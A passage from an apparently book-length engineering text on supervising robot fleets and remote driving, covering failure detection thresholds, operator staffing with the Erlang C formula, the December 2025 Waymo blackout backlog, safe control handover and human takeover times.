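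Under a budget of this kind, if the company recalculates the thresholds from version 13's scores, the robots will ask for help about as often as before, whether version 13 is better or worse than version 12. If it is worse, many of the extra failures will happen without a call. Keeping version 12's thresholds isn't safe either, because the same score may mean something different coming from the retrained model. Engineers have to check the thresholds against actual failures after each update.

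The company could instead set the threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that the robot will fail without help, F the cost of that failure and c the cost of a call. If an operator can reliably prevent the failure, the robot should call whenever

p × F > c, or p > c/F.

If a call takes three minutes of an operator's time and a spilled bin takes an hour to clear up, the robot should call when its chance of failure exceeds 3/60, or 5%. This works only if the robot's estimates are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the attempts it gives a 5% chance of failure do fail. The robot also spends time waiting for an operator, so the threshold should be higher when operators are busy.

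### What false alarms and misses cost

Suppose the 200 robots make 6,000 fetches an hour, of which 1%, or 60, would fail without help. A detector that catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful fetches would catch 57 failures and miss three, but it would also raise 297 false alarms. At three minutes per call, the 354 calls would keep nearly 18 operators busy. Even if an operator could dismiss a false alarm in one minute, the calls would still keep almost eight operators busy.

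Most calls are false alarms because successful fetches far outnumber failures. To keep the total at 100 calls an hour, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 0.7% of successful fetches. As updates make the policy more reliable, a smaller share of the calls will be about real failures. Operators who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss calls without looking properly.

Misses are harder to count because nobody is watching when they happen. An auditor who reviewed 100 randomly chosen recordings from that hour would have about a 5% chance of finding one of the three missed failures. Checking each bin when it reaches the packing station would probably reveal more, but not whether a robot had nearly hit a person on the way.

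### How well robots detect their own failures

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for running and retraining several robots at once. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the robot's current attempt with recordings of humans doing the task. FLOAT takes the policy's internal representation of the camera images so far and aligns it with each recording using optimal transport, a method that matches two sequences so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. FLOAT's score is the distance to the closest recording, so a high score means that the attempt resembles none of the recordings and is probably going wrong.

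The researchers set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from successful attempts. They adjust that percentile whenever FLOAT misses a failure or raises a false alarm. In their tests, they used 30 attempts to set the threshold, then froze it and measured performance on 30 more.

Across four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a mango in a drawer, FLOAT achieved nearly 95% accuracy, defined as the average of the shares of failed and successful attempts it classified correctly. In a separate comparison on two of the tasks, its accuracy was 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug on a holder. With those two accuracies, the four-task average could not exceed about 93.7% even if the other two were perfect, so the detector's performance probably varies between runs as well as between tasks. In the mug task, FLOAT missed about 22% of failures and raised an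 alarm in about 18% of successful attempts. At those rates, operators of a fleet where only 1% of attempts fail would get far more false alarms than real ones.

FLOAT can raise a false alarm when a robot takes unusually long over a step that it eventually completes. It can also detect a failure several steps late, because it reacts to deviations rather than predicting them. A late call does little harm if a robot has dropped a towel, but would be useless if the robot were about to hit someone.

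When FLOAT raises an alarm, the robot joins a queue and the next free operator takes the earliest request. If the robot has tipped over its cup of marbles, ARMADA moves the arm back to an earlier position while a person picks up the marbles. Remote operators cannot do that cleanup, so a warehouse would also need staff on site.

With ARMADA, the share of the work that needed human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system that needs someone to watch the robot full-time. ARMADA's rate had further to fall because it started higher, as moving the arm back requires more human help. Yu and colleagues also ran three robots at once and collected more than twice as much human correction as with one robot in the same time. This is encouraging, but three robots rarely have to queue for human help.

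### How many robots one person can serve

Engineers call the number of robots one person can control the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must spend on it before she can leave it again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose each warehouse robot calls for help once every two hours and each call takes three minutes. The robot works alone for 117 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, so the fan-out is 120/3 = 40. Two hundred robots would need five operators. Waymo's ratio of roughly one assistant to 43 cars is similar, though its cars and calls are very different.

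Five operators would be enough only if the robots' calls were evenly spaced. In practice, two or three robots call at once and then none call for several minutes, and operators can't use the quiet time to get ahead on later calls. With exactly five operators, the queue would tend to grow for as long as the robots kept working.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the wait. Let n be the number of operators, s the average length of a call, and a the average number of operators that the calls keep busy. Here, 100 calls an hour at three minutes each give a = 5. The probability that a robot has to wait is

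P = [aⁿ/n! × n/(n − a)] / [Σ aᵏ/k! + aⁿ/n! × n/(n − a)],

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1. The mean wait over all calls is P × s/(n − a).

| Operators | Robots that must wait | Mean wait | Time operators are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 106 seconds | 83% |
| 7 | 32% | 29 seconds | 71% |
| 8 | 17% | 10 seconds | 63% |
| 10 | 4% | 1 second | 50% |

Seven operators look like a sensible choice, since the sixth and seventh shorten the wait a great deal and an eighth would shorten it by only another 19 seconds per call. But the wait depends heavily on how long calls last. If operators needed four minutes per call instead of three, perhaps because they had to work out what an unfamiliar version was doing, the formula gives a mean wait of about ten minutes with seven operators. The queue stays short because operators are idle for 29% of their shift, so that idle time is not a good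 reason to cut one.

### Which robot gets help first

A first-come queue is simple and works well when waits are short, but the order matters more when they are long. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) develops rules for sharing a few human supervisors among many robots that learn from their help. At each time step, the system gives every robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

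Their preferred scoring method ranks robots that cannot continue first, then those that are uncertain what to do, and then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it instead leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can teach the others. The researchers judged the methods by return on human effort, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the human time it used, adjusted for the numbers of robots and humans.

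In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It helped less in a task where a robot hand turned a cube. The researchers suspect that freeing stuck robots first mainly gave them another chance to drop the cube. The simulated supervisors were trained programs that could move between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly. The advantage was small in a physical test with four robot arms and two people.

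Hoque and colleagues assume that the robots are independent, which isn't true in an aisle. If robot 57 is blocking twelve others, helping it first frees thirteen robots. A warehouse should increase a robot's score by the number of robots it is blocking. Safety needs a separate rule, because the scoring in *Fleet-DAgger* aims to get the most work and learning from each hour of human help. A robot that is blocking a fire exit should come first, whatever its score.

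### When 80 robots stop at once

The Erlang C formula also assumes that robots call independently, but robots that share one model do not always do so. Suppose sunlight through a skylight makes a pattern on the main aisle that version 13 mistakes for a hole in the floor, and eighty robots stop within a minute.

Seven operators who spend three minutes on each call can handle 140 calls an hour. If no other calls arrive, they need 80 × 3/7, or about 34 minutes, to release all 80 robots. If ordinary calls continue at 100 an hour, the operators can release only 40 of the stopped robots each hour, so clearing the backlog takes about two hours. It would actually take closer to an hour and a half, because robots that have already stopped don't make new calls. These estimates assume that the sunlight doesn't stop a robot again after its release. If it does so on the robot's next trip, the backlog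 may not clear until the sun moves.

The staffing figures would not show any of this beforehand. A fleet can run for months with a mean wait of 29 seconds, and then one update or one patch of sunlight can raise the wait to more than half an hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis faced this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

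The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked during smaller outages. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in their requests created a backlog.

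At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the cars mostly managed by themselves early in the blackout, but by evening more of them were meeting dark intersections and sending requests, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The requests overwhelmed Waymo's 70 or so remote staff, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

The number of intersections does not fully explain the backlog. If cars had asked about all 7,000 signals in the five hours or so before Waymo paused the service, and each answer had taken a minute, about 24 people could have handled the requests. The same staff were also serving other cities, and the requests were not evenly spread, but waiting cars probably made the backlog worse too. A car waiting in an intersection holds up traffic, including other Waymo cars, which may then need help themselves. The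 Erlang C formula doesn't allow for a longer queue producing more calls in this way.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also considered whether the cars had lost their connection or had rejected the advice they received. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo's blog post, regulatory filing and testimony all describe a backlog of requests, so many of the cars must have stayed connected. But all three accounts come from the company, and some cars may have lost their connection.

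Waymo initially did not disclose how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. By the hearing, officials had company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two for every car that had entered the area. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* also reports that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

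The backlog also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers, who were best placed to say which car was blocking a fire engine, called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline of Waymo's withdrawal. At 4 p.m., almost three hours into the outage, Waymo told a newspaper that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused service at 6 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive wrote that every car had pulled over or was on its way back. Service resumed the next day.

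Waymo then updated its whole fleet to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but in some cases a car will now proceed where it would previously have waited for a human to confirm. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how many checks the update removed or how the cars perform without them.

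Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is largely right, because each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, but the design was part of the problem. Having each car request help and wait for an answer is reasonable for a few dozen cars. Waymo applied the same rule to hundreds without making sure that enough people could respond if all the cars requested help at once.

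The update also addresses only one cause of mass stoppages. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

### Preparing for a surge

After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff, according to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail. Backup staff would help, but they are an expensive way to deal with a fault that affects many robots at once. To release the 80 warehouse robots within five minutes while also answering ordinary calls, the company would need about 53 operators, of whom 48 would normally have nothing to do. Doubling the staff from seven to 14 would still leave a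 backlog for 27 minutes. Sharing operators with other warehouses would work if the trouble were local, but not if the other warehouses had installed the same faulty update.

Group commands are much faster. An operator could look at two or three of the stopped robots, see that the "hole" is sunlight and tell all 80 to continue. But one mistake then affects every robot. If an operator is wrong 10% of the time, 80 separate decisions would produce about eight errors, while a group command has a 10% chance of producing 80. The average is the same, but 80 robots driving into a real hole would be far worse than eight robots making unrelated mistakes. The operator should send the command to one or two robots first and watch what happens. A group command to park needs less caution, provided the robots have somewhere safe to go.

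The company can also reduce the number of questions by letting robots share answers. For example, when an operator confirms that a patch of floor is safe, other robots could use that answer for the next ten minutes. Robots could also ask less when the queue is long. In the earlier example of the hanging film, asking an operator who is wrong 10% of the time was worth 5.7, and acting at once was worth 1. If each minute of waiting lowers the value of asking by 0.2, acting at once is better when the expected wait is longer than about 23 minutes. But if the possible harm were −200 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth −53, and the robot should give up the job and park. If a company raises the threshold for every question during a surge, its robots will act without asking even where the possible harm is greatest, and no operator will be available to stop them.

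A better fallback state helps whatever the cause of the surge. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits for help should affect how engineers classify it. He suggests that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not may belong in level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, in which a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, in which the system can reach safety by itself. A warehouse robot could reverse into a side bay before it calls, or move there if nobody answers within 30 seconds. Eighty robots in side bays would still lose half an hour of work, but they would not block the aisles or cause further calls. Moving to a side bay would also work if the network failed, when spare operators and group commands would not help.

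For that reason, the fallback state deserves the most investment, followed by group commands. Extra staff make more sense for ordinary variation in calls and for the few robots that cannot reach a bay.

The company should also decide in advance when to stop giving robots new jobs. Waymo took nearly five hours from the start of the outage to pause its service, and by then its cars were blocking fire engines. With seven operators and ordinary calls, 15 or more robots would be waiting only about 0.2% of the time. A queue that long nearly always means something has gone wrong across the fleet, so the dispatch software could stop assigning jobs at that point without waiting for a manager to notice.

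## Taking control and giving it back

An operator who answers a robot's call for help may decide that she has to drive it herself. Control then passes from the policy to her and, perhaps a minute later, back again. Each switch takes a fraction of a second, during which the robot may receive steering commands from both the operator and the policy, or from neither.

### The sequence

Suppose robot 57 has stopped in front of the hanging film again. It sends a request with its camera picture, its position and the reason it stopped. An operator acknowledges the request, which reserves the robot for her but does not yet give her control. She looks around through the cameras, then presses "take control". The robot gives her sole authority over its wheels and arm, deletes any movements the policy has already queued, and confirms the change. She drives it past the film, stops it and offers control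 back. The policy makes a new plan from the current camera images, she confirms, and the robot drives on.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar order for remotely driven cars, in which the operator connects and assesses the situation before she sends any driving commands. Keeping acknowledgement separate from transfer lets her look around without being responsible for a moving machine. It also stops a second operator from answering the same call.

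Either the policy or the operator may steer the robot, but not both at once. If the policy steers left around a pallet while the operator steers right, a robot that averages their commands will drive straight into it, and one that follows the latest command will zigzag towards it. Each party may also treat the other's steering as an error and correct harder. Stopping is an exception, and both the operator and the robot's collision sensors should be able to stop it at any time, since two stop commands cannot conflict.

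The robot should keep the record of who has authority, because only the robot receives both the operator's commands and the policy's. It can give each takeover a new number and discard any command that carries an old one. Otherwise, a steering command delayed two seconds by a congested network could arrive after the hand-back and turn a robot that the policy is driving. The operator's authority should also lapse if the robot receives nothing from her desk for, say, half a second.

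Neither side can be certain that its last message arrived, because the network can lose a confirmation as easily as a command. The safest design leaves the robot stationary whenever there is doubt.

| Step | What the robot does if the connection drops |
|---|---|
| Request | Stays stopped, repeats the request, and moves to a side bay if it can do so safely |
| Acknowledgement | Keeps control but stays stopped; the server returns the call to the queue after a set time |
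| Transfer of authority | Stays stopped until the operator's first command arrives; her screen shows "operator driving" only once the robot has confirmed |
| Cancellation of queued actions | Finishes deleting them, which needs no connection |
| Human control | Brakes to a halt; does not repeat her last command or restart the policy |
| Hand-back | Stays stopped until her confirmation arrives |

If the connection breaks while the operator is driving, letting the policy resume is risky, even though the robot can normally drive itself. The robot requested help because the policy could not handle the situation, and the operator may have left it halfway through the film, at an angle the policy never produces. A car in a traffic lane also needs a way to pull over without help. In the letters that began the Senate inquiry, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked what the companies' cars do when the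 remote connection fails, and noted that the industry had published little about it.

### Actions the policy has already planned

Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements at once. A policy that plans one second ahead at 30 commands a second produces 30 commands at a time. If the operator takes over after the sixth, 24 remain, and at 2 metres a second they would carry the robot another 1.6 metres. The robot has to delete the remaining commands at the moment of transfer. It may also be computing the next sequence then, so each sequence should carry the number of the control period in which the policy began computing it. The robot can then discard any sequence that finishes after that period has ended.

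Deleting the command queue may leave the wheels coasting and let the arm sag and drop its bin. A separate routine has to brake the wheels and hold the arm still until the operator's first command arrives.

### Switching without a jump

When control returns to an automatic controller, its first output may differ sharply from the human's last one. Process engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which resets the controller's stored term so that the two outputs are equal.

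A proportional-integral controller, a standard type in industry, shows how this works. Its output is

u = Kₚ × e + I,

where e is the error (the target minus the measured value) and Kₚ is a fixed multiplier. I is the stored term. At every step of length Δt, the controller adds Kᵢ × e × Δt to it, so I keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. This is how the controller learns that a ramp needs more motor power than a flat floor.

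Suppose such a controller sets the motor power of a robot with a target speed of 1 metre a second. Kₚ is 50 and Kᵢ is 20, with power in per cent. The stored term was 30 on the flat floor before the operator took over. She drives up a long ramp for 40 seconds at 55% power, and the robot moves at 0.8 metres a second. The error is 0.2, so the first part of the formula gives 50 × 0.2 = 10.

| Stored term at hand-back | First automatic output |
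|---|---|
| Left at 30 | 40%, so the robot slows sharply on the ramp |
| Allowed to grow while she drove, to 30 + 20 × 0.2 × 40 = 190 | 200%, which the motor caps at 100%, so the robot lurches forward |
| Reset to 55 − 10 = 45 | 55%, the same as her last command |

With the reset, the stored term is 45.4 a tenth of a second later, and the output is 55.4%. Power then rises gently until the robot reaches its target speed.

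Taking control requires the same care as giving it back. If the operator's joystick is centred when she takes over a moving robot, her first command is zero speed and the robot brakes hard, so her controls should start from the robot's current output. Bumpless transfer removes only the jump, though. If the target speed is wrong for the ramp, the controller will still bring the robot smoothly to that speed.

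A learned policy usually has no single stored number to reset, but some policies keep a record of the recent past, such as the last few camera images or their own last few actions, and use it as input. If this record dates from before the takeover, the policy will plan as if the robot were still in front of the film. During human control, the robot should keep adding new images to the record and enter the operator's actions in place of the policy's own. If the resulting history is unlike anything in the training data, it may be safer to clear the record and let it refill while the robot stands still.

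The robot then has to join the new sequence of actions to the operator's last command. One method is to measure the gap between that command and the policy's first action, then subtract the whole gap from the first action and gradually less from later ones. Suppose the operator was driving at 0.3 metres a second and the policy's new sequence starts at 0.9. The robot subtracts 0.6 from the first action, 0.4 from the sixth, 0.2 from the eleventh and nothing from the sixteenth, so it speeds up over half a second instead of all at once. Some policies can also generate the rest of a sequence when given its first few actions, so engineers can set those to match the operator's.

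Fading works for speed, where every value between 0.3 and 0.9 is reasonable. It can fail for steering, because a path halfway between passing a pallet on the left and on the right runs into the pallet. If the robot is stationary at the hand-back, the operator's last speed and the policy's first can both be zero, so the wheel speed needs no fading. The arm should likewise hold its position until its new sequence starts from that position.

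### Touching the controls and controlling well

Software can transfer authority within a single control cycle, but a person needs much longer to take over. Most of the evidence comes from drivers of partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds that researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel, and others until her first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. In experiments it cites, the time to reach the controls hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. That time is therefore a poor measure of whether the driver understands what is happening on the road.

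Even the first conscious input may be bad. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They then compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
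|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five or fewer experiments each. The first row matters most for design because it suggests that people act faster when they have to. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign that the driver was alarmed, and it is weak evidence of how well she drove afterwards. Only five of the 129 experiments used real cars. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of slides on the work, adds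 that the study measured the speed of takeovers and not their quality, and that averages hide the much slower individuals who are most likely to crash.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied transfers of control that were not urgent. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take and return control when prompted, while either watching the automation or reading a newspaper. At a simulated 70 miles per hour, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The slowest would have covered about 800 metres in that time. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average. The slowest driver may have chosen to wait, since nobody had told the drivers to hurry,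 but a system that allows people to read has to be designed for such delays.

Liang and colleagues estimate how much time drivers need beyond the first input. In ten of the studies they reviewed, drivers responded in 2.65 seconds on average, but the studies recommended giving them 6 seconds more, or about 8.65 in total. The studies based their recommendations on different standards of success, so the figure is rough. Giving more time also has a limit, because drivers who receive a request very early may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

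### Remote operators start with less

A driver in the car can feel it brake and hear a horn behind her, but a remote operator has only what the cameras and microphones send. In a thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a scene, Mutzenich (2022) expects them to understand it less well than someone in the vehicle.

Researchers at Newcastle University timed remote drivers of a real 40-tonne electric lorry. Drivers who had been reading took an average of 5.3 seconds longer than attentive drivers to react when the lorry needed intervention, and 4.2 seconds longer to make strategic decisions (*Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time*, 2024). The seven warehouse operators are likely to be similarly distracted, since between calls they will be doing something else or helping another robot.

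Reisinger (2025), in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, put 47 people through simulated remote takeovers in city traffic. He varied how long they could watch before driving, how complicated the scene was, and whether the video included extra information from the car's sensors. Extra time helped most in complicated scenes, and the sensor information helped too. A warehouse could similarly give an operator more time to look at a crowded aisle than an empty one before taking over, and mark detected people and obstacles on her screen.

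Other aids look less useful. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, worked with Delft University of Technology on a remote driving seat that reproduces the vehicle's motion. The seat brought no measurable benefit to performance at low speeds, so a warehouse can probably do without one.

Remote staff also have to decide whether to take over at all. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people watch videos from three to nine simulated driverless cars and pass any stuck car to an imaginary remote driver. They intervened 92% of the time when a car asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved cars that had stopped for passengers. The interface normally showed an amber warning after a car had been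 stationary for ten seconds. People intervened more without this warning, possibly because it had reassured them that the car had detected the stop.

### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when automation does the work and she no longer follows what is happening closely enough to take over well. In 1995 the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field, and studied what happened when the program failed. People took longer to make decisions after the failure when their awareness of the situation was low. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had while the program was working.

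They traced the problem to several causes besides the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described. People become complacent and check less because the machine has usually been right. People also take in less when they receive information passively than when they use it to act, and automation may remove feedback they used to rely on. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a trade-off in a simulated control task with 30 people. Automation helped most when it carried out the actions, but taking people out of that work made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

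People in Bogg and Birrell's study often followed the cars' own messages, but this does not establish that they were complacent. Most of the cars that did not ask for help were fine, so leaving them alone was usually right. A test of complacency would need to measure the share of cars that were stuck but had not asked for help that people missed.

The usual remedy for lost awareness is to keep people involved in the task while the automation runs. That may suit a driver with one car, but it does not work for an operator responsible for a share of 200 robots. When a robot calls for help, she has not been watching it, so she has to work out the situation from scratch. To do that, she needs the scene to stay still for a few seconds.

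Having more time to take control does not restore an operator's lost skill. An operator who has not driven for a month may understand the situation in the aisle perfectly and still oversteer, as Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operators did. Even a little practice seems to help, because the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis were one second faster on their second takeover, although they may also have been expecting the request. Regular drills are the obvious remedy. In the meantime, the company could require a second operator or a lower speed limit when an operator has not driven recently.

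### When to start from a standstill

At 10 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 4.5 metres a second. It travels about 1.1 metres during a connection delay of 0.25 seconds, and another 22 metres if the operator then needs five seconds to grasp the situation. Five seconds is near the low end of the range in the UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, which reports that drivers take 3 to 20 seconds to regain awareness after a request.

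| Time before the human controls well | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 2 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds (connection only) | 1.1 metres | 0.5 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (mean in Zhang and colleagues) | 12 metres | 5.4 metres |
| 5 seconds | 22 metres | 10 metres |
| 8.65 seconds (average time suggested by ten studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed) | 39 metres | 17 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 115 metres | 51 metres |

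With speed v, braking rate a and a total time t before the operator is ready, the vehicle needs a clear path of

v × t + v²/(2a).

At 10 miles per hour, with t = 5.25 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the distance is about 27 metres. The agent must also steer itself safely over that distance, but it usually calls for a driver because it cannot steer safely alone.

An operator can therefore take direct control safely only when the agent is stopped, unless she was already watching it and it can be relied on to drive until she is ready. In a fleet where operators answer calls, both conditions are rarely met. When they are, taking over a moving agent is reasonable. For example, an operator might follow one robot for half a minute as it approaches a loading dock, then take over at an agreed point while the policy is still driving well. She can still give a moving robot a stop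 command at any time.

Tesla's limit of 2 miles per hour for remote takeover comes close to this rule, although a car at that speed still travels 4.5 metres in five seconds. Speed during human control also needs a limit, because a takeover that starts from a standstill can still end in a crash. The Tesla that hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour would not move forward before the remote operator took over. In the earlier example of a remote stop, 1.5 seconds passed before the robot started to brake. If it then brakes at 2 metres a second squared, the operator has to drive at no more than about 0.6 metres a second, a slow walk, to stop within one metre of where she could first have seen an obstacle.

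*Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on connection delay, describes its participants' remote driving as "good enough" but calls for studies in real-world conditions. Until there are more such studies, a company should base its speed limit on its own worst measured delays rather than the average.

### Giving control back

Researchers have studied handing control back much less than taking it. All 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis concern humans taking control from a machine. Yet handing it back has its own risks, because the operator is ready to leave and the policy has to continue from a position the operator chose.

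In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the operator first guides the car back into a safe state and then requests autonomous driving. One expert stressed that the car must notify the operator when autonomous driving is available again. After the switch, the operator watches the car, can step in if something goes wrong, and then disconnects. If the car does not switch automatically, the operator tries to stop it and hands over manually.

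To leave robot 57 in a safe state, she should drive it past the film to the middle of a clear aisle, point it along its route and stop. If the film is still in view of a side camera, the policy may keep the robot still and call her again. If the robot is tight against a shelf, it may be in a position that hardly appears in its training data. Before it moves again, the robot should run its policy on the current images and show her its planned path. This check would reveal whether the policy plans to turn round and go back through the film.

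The expert should hand back control with a deliberate command. Letting go of the joystick should only stop the robot, since she may have let go to answer the phone. Before resuming, the robot should check that its new actions start from its current position and that it is running the same model version as when she took over. It should start slowly, and she should watch it for perhaps ten seconds before leaving.

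In the warehouse, with seven operators and 100 calls an hour, those ten seconds lengthen every call from 180 to 190 seconds and raise the mean wait from 29 seconds to about 44, by the Erlang C formula. During a surge, operators will want to skip the check, and a bad hand-back will then produce a second call from the same robot. The company could save time by requiring the full check only after direct control, since an operator who answers a question never takes over the steering. If an operator cannot find a place from which the policy plans a sensible path, she should park the robot in a side bay and send somebody from the warehouse floor to fetch it.

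## Preventing confusion about which mode and version is running

A takeover can go wrong if the operator is mistaken about who has control. Suppose the company has added a timeout, so a robot goes back to work by itself after 60 seconds without a command. An operator has driven robot 57 halfway past the hanging film when her phone rings. While she talks, a colleague on the warehouse floor walks up to pull the film away. The operator expects the robot to stay still until she moves the joystick, but after 60 seconds it drives off.

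### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the machine is in another. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* therefore treats it as a joint breakdown of human and machine.

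Mode confusion is the mistaken belief that leads to the error. Automation surprise is a wider term. Rushby (2002) uses it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* for any case where an automated system doesn't behave as its operator expects. An operator can know the mode and still be surprised, as in the earlier example of an update that arrived during a takeover.

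Simple devices act only on command, so confusion about the mode does no harm until the user gives one. Sarter and Woods point out that a machine that works by itself for long periods also allows errors of omission, in which the person fails to step in. The operator on the phone made this kind of error.

In a simulator study, 20 airline pilots faced events chosen to probe how well they understood the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some of these pilots (15%) could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it when they needed it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation without error, and one of the four said he was just following the standard procedure.

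Later in the session, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and 14 also believed that at least one inappropriate way would work. The scenario concentrated on weak points, so these figures do not measure how often pilots get confused in ordinary flying. They do show that trained professionals lose track of modes mostly when something unusual happens and time is short, which is also when a warehouse robot calls for help.

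### Three causes

Sometimes the system changes mode by itself. Rushby retells a case from a NASA simulator study in which a captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode. A tenth of a second later, too soon for any pilot to have noticed the change and held back, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off at about 5,500.

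The same command can also do different things in different modes. A few seconds earlier, the captain's adjustment would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed. Sarter and Woods describe a fatal crash at Bangalore as another example. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before, so the selection also started a mode that idles the engines. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

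Finally, the display may not show clearly which mode is active. In one cockpit that Sarter and Woods discuss, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot has to check a separate indication to know which one the aircraft will follow.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* explains that people may misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how it behaves or fail to predict what comes next. All three causes contributed to the missed altitude, since the main warning that the captain's adjustment would cancel the levelling-off was a small window that had gone blank. A clearer display would not have been enough. A large label saying "autonomous", for example, helps only with misidentification.

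Robots can also change what they are doing for reasons the user cannot see. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke analyses an automated wheelchair whose back end swings out in a forward curve and could hit an obstacle behind the user's head. The automation prevents this by changing direction or speed, but the user does not notice what happened. A remote operator looking through a robot's front camera has the same blind spot.

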